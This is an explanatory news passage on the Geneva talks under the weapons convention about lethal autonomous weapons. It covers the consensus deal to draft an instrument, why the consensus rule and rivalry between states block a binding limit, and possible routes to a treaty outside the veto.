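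Early on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. ABC Color describes this as opening formal negotiations, while Khaama Press says the parties failed to launch any. The accounts differ because of the agreement's wording, under which the expert group will draft an instrument and also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. States have therefore agreed to write rules, but not that the rules will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open, while the ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

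### Why wide agreement produced no limit

Hardly anyone in Geneva defended letting machines kill without human control. Even Russia called human control important. Countries disagreed about whether to accept a rule that others could enforce.

The consensus requirement explains part of the result. If each of the 128 parties were 99% likely to accept a text, and they decided independently, the chance of all of them accepting it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments don't actually decide independently, but one determined objector can still block a text.

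Rivalry explains more of the resistance to a limit. Suppose a government most prefers that neither it nor its rival has these weapons. It values that outcome at 3, both having them at 1, being the only one to have them at 2, and being the only one without them at −5. If it thinks its rival will keep the agreement with probability *c*, keeping it too is worth 3*c* − 5(1 − *c*), and building the weapons is worth 2*c* + (1 − *c*). Keeping the agreement is better only if *c* is greater than 6/7, about 86%. A government that wants the limit can therefore refuse it because it is only 80% sure that its rival will comply. Inspectors would struggle to make it much more confident than that, because an army can make weapons autonomous by updating their software.

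The states that want a treaty can get around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, 65 parties, a majority, can call a negotiating conference, according to Stop Killer Robots. States could also negotiate outside the convention, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and neither the United States nor Russia joined the cluster munitions ban. Members may also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries bordering Russia moved to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. A treaty without the great powers could still stop its members from making or selling autonomous weapons. That would matter if criminal groups can already buy or build them, as Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told KPBS.

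The parties to the same convention have already agreed on one limit by consensus. In 1995 they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, largely because blinding seemed inhumane, and before armies had come to depend on such weapons. The United States, Russia and China later accepted the ban. Many generals now fear losing a war if they lack autonomous drones, a fear few had about blinding lasers.
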